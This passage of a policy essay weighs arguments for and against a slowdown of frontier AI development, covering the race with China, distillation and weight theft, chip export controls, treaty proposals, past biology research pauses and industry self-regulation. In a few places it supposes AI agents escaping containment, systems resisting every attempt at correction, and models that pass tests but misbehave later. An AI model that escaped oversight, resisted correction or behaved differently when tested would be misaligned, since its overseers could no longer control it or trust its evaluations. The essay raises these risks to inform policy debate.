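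A pause would not erase what Chinese researchers already know, and some knowledge spreads without access to a model. Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others work hard to repeat it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information.

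American companies can also restrict copying without slowing down. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, according to ChinaTalk. But resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a coding agent has to show users its code and most of its actions even when its reasoning is hidden. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that distillation deserves particular attention because it probably matters a great deal and is relatively fixable. It proposes asking how large the gap between American and Chinese models would become during a slowdown, instead of how large it is today.

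### Stolen models

Someone who copied a finished model's weights would not need to catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other states can steal weights and research secrets, and says the laboratories are not on track to withstand a state attacker. 80,000 Hours thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but does not identify any theft.

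If stealing is that easy, building faster does little to protect the lead, because the thief gets a better model. A pause spent on security would protect it more, and Anthropic cited protecting its weights as one reason for its six-week delay. A stolen model would also be less useful to a country short of chips, because the country would need them to run many copies and to train a successor.

### Whether chip controls can preserve the lead

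Computing power is the part of America's lead that is hardest to copy. Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one, while AI Futures Project has used a ratio of five to one. Both countries divide their chips among many firms and purposes, so neither ratio describes what a single company can use.

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a leading Chinese one. Because research is hard to split into parallel tasks, the American laboratory's research is only about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) when the two have equally good models. By the same rule, it could move 43 percent of its computing power from research to safety and customers, keep twice as much for research as its Chinese rival, and still work about 1.4 times as fast.

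This margin would shrink if China pooled its chips in one national project, or if Chinese companies obtained many more American chips. CFR reports that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Companies can also rent chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes this loophole as harder to close. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on such rentals, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly postponed releases because it has fewer chips. AI Futures Project estimates that the controls, despite their flaws, make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies.

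Tighter controls could also bring retaliation. China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for guided missiles and drones. American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. Trump has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing has avoided them so that its own industry can develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to spend about ten years catching up in chip production and accept somewhat weaker models in the meantime. If that is the plan, controls could protect a slowdown of several years but could not preserve America's lead forever.

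Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down. In November he backed three bills on export controls, which Zvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. New export controls are probably unnecessary for a six-week delay, but they would matter much more if a law slowed every American company for a year.

### How large a lead is enough

Those who consider any delay reckless have a stronger argument than the number of months lost. If AI begins to build its own successors, a small advantage could grow quickly, and a country that lost its lead during a short pause might never recover it. China might also get more out of equally good models, because it is strong in manufacturing and can deploy new technology quickly. Amodei himself wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Leavy (2026) says in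 *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Trump's instincts on the subject are right.

But faster self-improvement also makes losing control of the technology more likely, so it is a reason for caution as well as speed. Parrack says haste has already set OpenAI back weeks or months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to use up much of the American lead, but not all of it. Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier far beyond where American companies had stopped.

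Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the US needs to be and got no clear answer. She infers from American policy that the implied answer is always "the larger, the better". She regards the worry about China as mostly psychological, because people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and keep finding new signs that China is about to win. Her explanation does not show that the worry is wrong, but anyone who cites China as a reason not to slow down should be able to say how large a lead would be enough. Otherwise, no measurement of the lead could count against the objection.

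### What Beijing says and requires

Chinese officials do not accept that the United States is holding back for everyone's safety. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that "confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Xi Jinping has called for a governance framework among the countries of the Global South and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

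The complaint about containment has some basis. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machinery from Chinese companies and to limit their remote use of data centres abroad. He asked for China's cooperation in the same essay, but the controls that would make an American slowdown safer also give Beijing a reason to distrust it. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, argues that stronger controls would improve Washington's negotiating position if it ever wanted a treaty.

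Under interim measures in force since August 2023, China requires a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The United States has no comparable federal requirement. But China's measures exempt research and systems that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do little to restrain training or internal use, and a developer could comply fully while still racing to build more capable systems.

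### Talks and treaty proposals

After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

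The United States and China have struggled to settle even narrower disputes. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials complained about distillation. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). On 16 November, the United States announced further limits on chips for China, two days before a summit in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi were expected to meet again.

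The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea on 30 November, according to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan. Governments could agree to that principle without slowing AI development, because it sets no limit that an inspector could check.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a much more detailed proposal in November 2025. Its draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would track AI chips, move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, and let inspectors check how operators used them. The treaty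 would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing models.

Under these limits, both countries would have to stop training models on a scale they reached long ago. Epoch AI's data put the training of GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴. The treaty would answer the China objection if the inspections worked, because neither side could use the other's restraint to move ahead. But it would require Trump to reverse his policy and Beijing to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

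The United States could prepare to verify an agreement before China accepted one. IFP's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, funding verification research, and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing power without their cooperation. This monitoring would be useful even without a treaty. If American officials could tell when a Chinese developer was preparing an unusually large training run, Congress could pass a law that slowed American companies but let them speed up again as the gap closed.

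## Which should come first: the arguments and the precedents

Even if American officials were sure China would not pull ahead, they would still have to decide whether a slowdown should come before or after regulation. Biologists and chemical manufacturers have faced similar choices, and their experience is evidence for or against several claims people now make about AI.

### Three research pauses in biology

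The main argument for a voluntary halt is that it gives people time to write good rules. In his September essay, Amodei says that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. But people may not use the time well, and developers who stopped may start again before the rules are ready.

The early history of genetic engineering offers some support for the argument. In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She dropped the experiment after her instructor on a summer course warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that in 1973 another student from Berg's laboratory worked with the senior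 scientists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal genes in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer later patented the method. Mertz had wider doubts about genetic engineering, but her case shows that even in a university, a researcher who holds back alone can lose out to colleagues who carry on.

Berg then sought a halt that would cover everyone. In April 1974 he led a committee of biologists that, according to *Asilomar Conference*, requested a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines, and a conference. *Science* published the committee's letter on 26 July. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history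 of science.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most agreed that research should resume under strict guidelines, and their agreement ended the moratorium after about seven months. NIH issued the guidelines in July 1976, assigning each type of experiment a level of laboratory precautions from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines allowed for amendments, and NIH relaxed them within a few years as researchers found that the dangers were minimal.

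The moratorium began before anyone had come to harm and led to detailed rules that let the work continue, but the rules bound only institutions that received federal money for such research. That was enough at first, because NIH paid for the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw its support. No single funder has that kind of control over AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers.

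Commercial interests also weakened the biologists' restraint. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise them led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the subsequent race to clone the insulin gene. Scientists kept to the moratorium while they were competing mainly for discoveries, but some were less careful once a valuable product was at stake, and AI companies are already competing for products.

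Influenza researchers made a similar pledge in 2012. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January, the studies' main authors and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They extended the pause and ended it themselves a year after it began. By then NIH had shown researchers a draft framework for deciding which H5N1 projects to fund, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not issue the final version until about four weeks later. Among other things, it required projects to address an important public-health question that no safer method could answer.

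A third pause was compulsory for those it covered. In 2014, federal laboratories reported several accidents, including shipments of live anthrax bacteria that staff believed they had killed. In October the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, however long that took. After two international symposia, a risk-benefit study and a report by an expert board, HHS lifted the pause for its own funding in December 2017.

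| Pause | Who had to stop | Length | What ended it | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Researchers everywhere, by voluntary agreement | About 7 months | The Asilomar meeting | NIH guidelines, 17 months later, for federally funded institutions |
| H5N1 influenza, January 2012 | The 39 researchers who signed | 12 months | The signatories' own decision | An HHS funding framework, about a month later |
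| Federal funding, October 2014 | Projects with US government money | About 38 months at HHS | A new HHS review policy | The same policy |

These cases support using a halt to prepare rules, provided it lasts long enough and someone is writing the rules in the meantime. The biologists took two years to get from the moratorium to the NIH guidelines, though research resumed under the Asilomar recommendations well before that. Anthropic's delay is six weeks so far, and OpenAI's pauses were shorter. Such delays give a company time to repair its security but give Congress very little time to legislate. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws, according to an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan.

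The biologists also had less to lose by stopping. A university laboratory that paused one kind of experiment could usually work on something else, and it had no shareholders or customers waiting for a new product. Because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than its critics feared, the success of the moratorium doesn't show that voluntary rules could have contained a serious danger.

### Voluntary programmes and the demand for law

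Critics of voluntary action can cite the same history. During the 1970s, federal, state and local legislators proposed legal controls on recombinant-DNA research, but none became law. According to *Trust in Science*, Berg later wrote that scientists had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, came to regret his early support for the moratorium and campaigned against any legislation. *Pathogen Security* presents the result as a success: "By being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation."

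That may have been a good outcome for a technology that proved fairly safe. If AI is much more dangerous, voluntary measures that prevent a law could do great harm. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why companies might offer such measures. Organising a political campaign is costly for the public, so companies can deter one by giving people enough of what they want that the rest is not worth fighting for.

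Suppose, for example, that a strict law would be worth 10 to the public, but a successful campaign for it would take effort equivalent to 4. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 6. If they volunteer measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, which isn't enough to justify the campaign. The public therefore accepts the measures and is better off by 1, while the companies avoid the stricter law. If a frightening accident then reduces the effort of campaigning to 1, the companies must offer measures worth more than 9 to prevent a law.

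The theory therefore predicts that companies will do more voluntarily when a law seems more likely. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases where membership of conservation groups rose, which the researchers used as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

In the example, the public gains from the voluntary measures because it can judge what they are worth. If the public mistakes measures worth 2 for measures worth 7, it gives up a campaign that would have left it with 6. It can also lose if companies withdraw the measures after the pressure has passed. Outsiders cannot easily judge a promise to slow AI development, and Anthropic has already replaced one pledge to pause with a weaker one. Accepting voluntary restraint is therefore riskier for the public in AI than in an industry whose emissions anyone can measure.

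*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials all became less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation when companies offered fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. If people respond to AI in the same way, the White House Accord, with its six signatories, could do more to weaken support for a law than Anthropic's decision to delay one training run.

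Congress has not followed that pattern so far. In the two months after the signing, legislators drafted SAFE and MONITOR and strengthened the FRONTIER Act. But several AI incidents and a Democratic election victory also pushed them towards regulation, so nobody can tell whether they would have gone further without the Accord. Trump has treated the Accord as a reason for companies to police themselves, as critics of voluntary action would expect from a government opposed to regulation.

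A voluntary programme that weakens support for a law does more harm if it also fails to change what companies do. The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Responsible Care required every member of the main trade association to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

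The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association told them they could "move at the pace that's right for them". When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association did not require outside inspections and had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. They note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors can impose on one another. AI companies would face the same problem if they tried to enforce a joint slowdown.

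King and Lenox used federal reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of a highly toxic substance could count as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit and compared that with its actual emissions. This let them compare large plants with small ones and see whether companies in Responsible Care improved faster than the rest.

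Companies that joined the programme polluted more on average, for their size and sector, than those that stayed out, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. A second analysis controlled for lasting differences between companies, and the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. But that analysis relied mainly on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore have good evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

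The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members sped up their cuts after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. This may be because Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it, which gave them more reason to improve, while members could answer complaints by pointing to the programme.

The findings of King and Lenox and those of Maxwell and colleagues are more compatible than they first appear. A credible threat of regulation can lead a company to pollute less, but a shared programme may reduce that threat for all its members, including those that do little, unless someone can identify and punish the members that do little.

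Defenders of voluntary action reply that companies can try out a practice before legislators require it. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent measures this way, and there are precedents. NIH developed its guidelines from recommendations scientists made at Asilomar. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks like those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written, and SAFE would make a company's promise of embedded evaluators a legal requirement.

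Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing, according to Basta, who defends the programme in the trade press but allows that it may have begun as a way to head off regulation. In *U.S. Chemical Industry Celebrates 35 Years of Responsible Care* (2023), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, credits the programme with changing how companies approach safety, but the council is judging its own programme. King and Lenox's data end before the programme became stricter.

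A template can save legislators time but may also lead them to copy its weaknesses. SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks without saying what level of risk is acceptable, much as Responsible Care required chemical companies to reduce waste without setting an amount. Legislators can learn most from company practice about practical questions, such as what access an evaluator needs or how quickly staff can detect an escaped agent. Company practice is a poor guide to how strict the law should be, because companies chose standards they were willing to meet.

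### Who should set the pace

Some critics think companies should have no part in deciding how fast AI advances. David Karpf makes this case against Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Anthropic's proposals all benefit the company and that it can revise them whenever they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

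Karpf's most specific objection concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but banks admit them only because the government requires it, and Karpf doubts that such monitoring works without the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they will not be independent if Anthropic's funders pay them as much as its own staff earn, and that if they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books before Enron's fraud came to light.

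Part of this objection doesn't apply to METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, whereas Arthur Andersen earned large fees from Enron. But METR's staff could still hope to work for Anthropic one day, and METR's funding doesn't resolve Karpf's point about authority.

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging comparison. It formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants, and King and Lenox cite earlier research that found the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could also turn to a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies and little competition. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". METR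 is well informed about Anthropic, but a regulator would have to impose the penalties.

Many people also distrust the evaluators. Three days after Amodei's first essay, Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that some safety organisations employ former staff of the leading laboratories, use their models for free and take money from funders focused on existential risk. Critics saw METR's personal and financial ties to Anthropic as disqualifying, and some people with Washington connections were considering starting their own evaluation groups. Olson also cites Meta's Oversight Board, which he calls largely toothless, as a reason to doubt self-regulation in technology.

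Most of the critics in Olson's article come from business and government, and some would lose money under stricter rules. The article is therefore better evidence of why influential people resist a slowdown than of what the public thinks. In the polls, most Americans say AI development is too fast, but that does not mean they want Anthropic to decide how fast it should go.

Even a trustworthy company might lack the right to make such decisions for everyone. People raised this complaint about Asilomar, where the participants included lawyers and 16 journalists but few of the people genetic engineering might affect. According to Yi, critics said the scientists treated the subject as a technical question of laboratory safety and left out wider moral and social issues. One participant later said the meeting "did little or nothing about the broader issues", such as how commercial biotechnology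 would affect universities and society.

But until there is a law, the companies will choose the pace, whether or not anyone thinks they should. A company that trains its next model on schedule is choosing a pace as much as one that waits six weeks. Amodei himself writes, in a passage Ya Libnan quotes, that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Karpf's argument is therefore a good reason to reject a voluntary slowdown as a replacement for law and to be careful about letting companies draft the law, but a much weaker reason for them to keep going at full speed in the meantime.

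### The case for doing neither

David Sacks thinks the rules Amodei wants would protect Anthropic from competition. According to Ya Libnan, he objects that audits, evaluators and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies that make many small custom models cannot. Spending $10 million a year on compliance would take about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate, but 20 percent for a company with $50 million in revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares adopting such rules to letting established drug companies design an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market.

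The size of the barrier depends on how legislators write the rule. Since 1984, American law has let makers of generic drugs rely on the original drug's safety trials if they show that their version is equivalent. A regulator could likewise let the maker of a small custom model rely on tests of the underlying model, if the changes had not removed any safeguards.

Most current proposals exempt small developers. California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Sacks's objection is much stronger against rules that cover every model. Some safety advocates want wider rules because people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards. Legislators who accept that argument would have to impose some of the costs Sacks describes or leave those models unregulated.

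Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley also say that a slowdown brokered by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. That depends on the kind of limit. Under a common limit on the rate of progress, such as letting every company double its models' ability once every eight months, the leader would stay ahead by the same proportion. A fixed capability threshold would protect Anthropic less, at least until the others reached it too, because the leader would have to stop first and the others could catch up.

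Anthropic's lobbying does not fit the simplest version of the charge, that it wants regulation in order to burden its rivals. A company with that aim would be expected to support strict rules for everyone, but Anthropic's October draft bill made it hard for the government to block any model. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock says the company's record is consistent with wanting to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. He fears that Anthropic will prevent strong regulation, whereas Sacks fears that the company will get it. The draft bill supports Bullock's account better, though its preemption of some state laws would have suited a company seeking rules on its own terms.

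In *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, Ojha accepts that safety rules can protect large companies, which can more easily pay for lawyers and auditors. But if a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, she thinks it would be strange to let its developer alone decide whether to release it. An airline passenger does not have to trust Boeing's account of its safety culture, because a regulator can ground the aircraft. The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to publish the standards, exempt small companies and keep the regulator independent, but it does not show that an unregulated market would be safe.

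Although he thought Amodei sincere, the investor Gavin Baker raised a different worry in a post that Olson quotes: "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Someone who shares that fear might oppose a licensing system even if it reduced accidents, because officials and a few companies would decide who could build the most capable models.

The Trump administration's opposition rests on suspicion of Anthropic, the race with China and an economic argument. Olson describes AI as one of the few reliable sources of growth in 2026 and reports that world markets fell on the Monday after the leading companies endorsed a slowdown. A brief fall in share prices is weak evidence of the long-term cost, but a long pause could leave expensive data centres underused and delay gains in productivity.

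Amodei himself describes how delay could harm patients. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about AI, patients who would otherwise have lived will die during any slowdown.

How much delay is worth accepting depends on the danger. Suppose a one-year delay would cause 8 million deaths by postponing cures, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. On average, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 80 million people instead, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 10 percentage points. These figures are invented and ignore every other benefit and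 harm, but they show why someone who takes extinction seriously can support a long delay and still care a great deal about new medicines.

Researchers could keep applying existing models to medicine during a slowdown, so it would delay only the additional benefit of stronger models. That benefit may be large if the next models are much better at science, and small if clinical trials and factories limit how quickly new treatments arrive.

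### The case for a ban

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar think a slowdown would lead to the same disaster a little later. Casar argues that people must not build AI that is too powerful for them to control. If a system could resist every attempt to correct it, a developer could not learn from mistakes in the usual way, and an extra 60 or 90 days between models would not help much unless researchers solved that problem in the meantime.

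Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield doubt that anyone can tell in advance which models are dangerous, and they think official approval could make the situation worse. Common Dreams reports that they warn of "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Approval might reassure an investor or minister who would otherwise have worried about a model.

Altman and Brockman do not support a ban, but one of their statements supports the case for one. They wrote that even if developers aligned an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If that is right, better alignment research cannot by itself justify building such a system. According to the Axios story in Ya Libnan, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

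Amodei answers that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use for attacks. On this view, a country that stops building advanced systems loses this protection as well as the technology's other benefits.

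He calls a ban "infeasible" and "undesirable" for different reasons. On feasibility, he may be right that an American ban would not stop other countries, but his own proposed law would not bind them either. Unlike a ban, though, his law would let a company keep advancing while it waited for an international agreement. His claim that a ban is undesirable depends mostly on his confidence in careful development, which Westover and Sheffield dispute.

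Officials have handled a similar problem with dangerous pathogens. Since 2013, American policy has required extra review of experiments that scientists could "reasonably" expect to create certain dangerous viruses. Later rules broadened that category. Some researchers objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on expectations, because once the result is known, it is too late to stop the work.

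AI regulators would have to make similar predictions, and so would the officials enforcing a ban, who would need to judge which training runs might produce superintelligence. A ban could avoid much of that uncertainty by setting its limit on training far below the dangerous level, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would, but it would then also prevent many systems that might have been safe.

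The record of pathogen reviews is mixed. Between 2018 and 2024, HHS evaluated four proposals under its 2017 policy. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of another, and rejected one, so case-by-case review can lead to a refusal. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did work that might create pathogens covered by the policy. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant work was escaping review. A ban on superintelligence with an unclear definition could have the same problem.

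One pathogen rule rests on reasoning close to that behind a ban. The 2013 framework allowed researchers to create a more transmissible virus only if natural evolution could also produce it. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would probably never exist outside the laboratory, creating it adds danger without protecting anyone. Supporters of a ban could say the same of superintelligence, which will threaten no one unless someone builds it. Amodei would answer that other people are going to build it, so careful developers need to understand it first. In a related change in 2017, the government began to allow work on any pathogen that was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether or not nature could produce it.

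The comparison depends on whether governments could stop everyone else from building superintelligence. If they could, there would be little reason to build it for protection, and its supporters would have to justify it by its other benefits. Otherwise, a national ban might leave the most dangerous work to the developers least willing to be careful.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

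Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could repeat the experiments on voluntary programmes, with AI companies in place of polluters, to find out whether a pledge to slow down makes voters or officials less interested in a law. Regulators can measure what an audit costs a small developer. Bullock proposes testing Anthropic's intentions by writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it.

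Other factual questions are harder. People disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether tests can identify a dangerous model before it causes harm, and whether other countries would stop if the United States did. More research on today's models would help with the first two, though a model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly later. Inspections and intelligence gathering would help with the third. Legislators will probably have to act before anyone has firm answers, so they also need to decide which mistake would be worse.

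That decision involves values. Two people could agree on how many deaths a year's delay would cause and how much it would reduce the chance of extinction, and still disagree about whether to wait. One might count the people who would never be born after an extinction, while the other counts only those alive today. They might also disagree about whether it is fair to put people who are already ill at greater risk to make everyone else safer.

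Better forecasts would not settle Baker and Casar's disagreement about power. Baker objects to a small group controlling the most capable AI, even if its members mean well, while Casar objects to anyone building AI that people cannot control and would give a government department wide powers to prevent it. Altman and Brockman's statement raises another question of values, whether people should keep control of their future even if a perfectly aligned AI would manage it better.

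Distrust of the companies involves both kinds of disagreement. Independent evaluators could show that a company keeps its promises and judges risks honestly, which would answer critics who think it does neither. That evidence would not satisfy someone who believes that no private company, however careful, has the right to take such risks with other people's lives.
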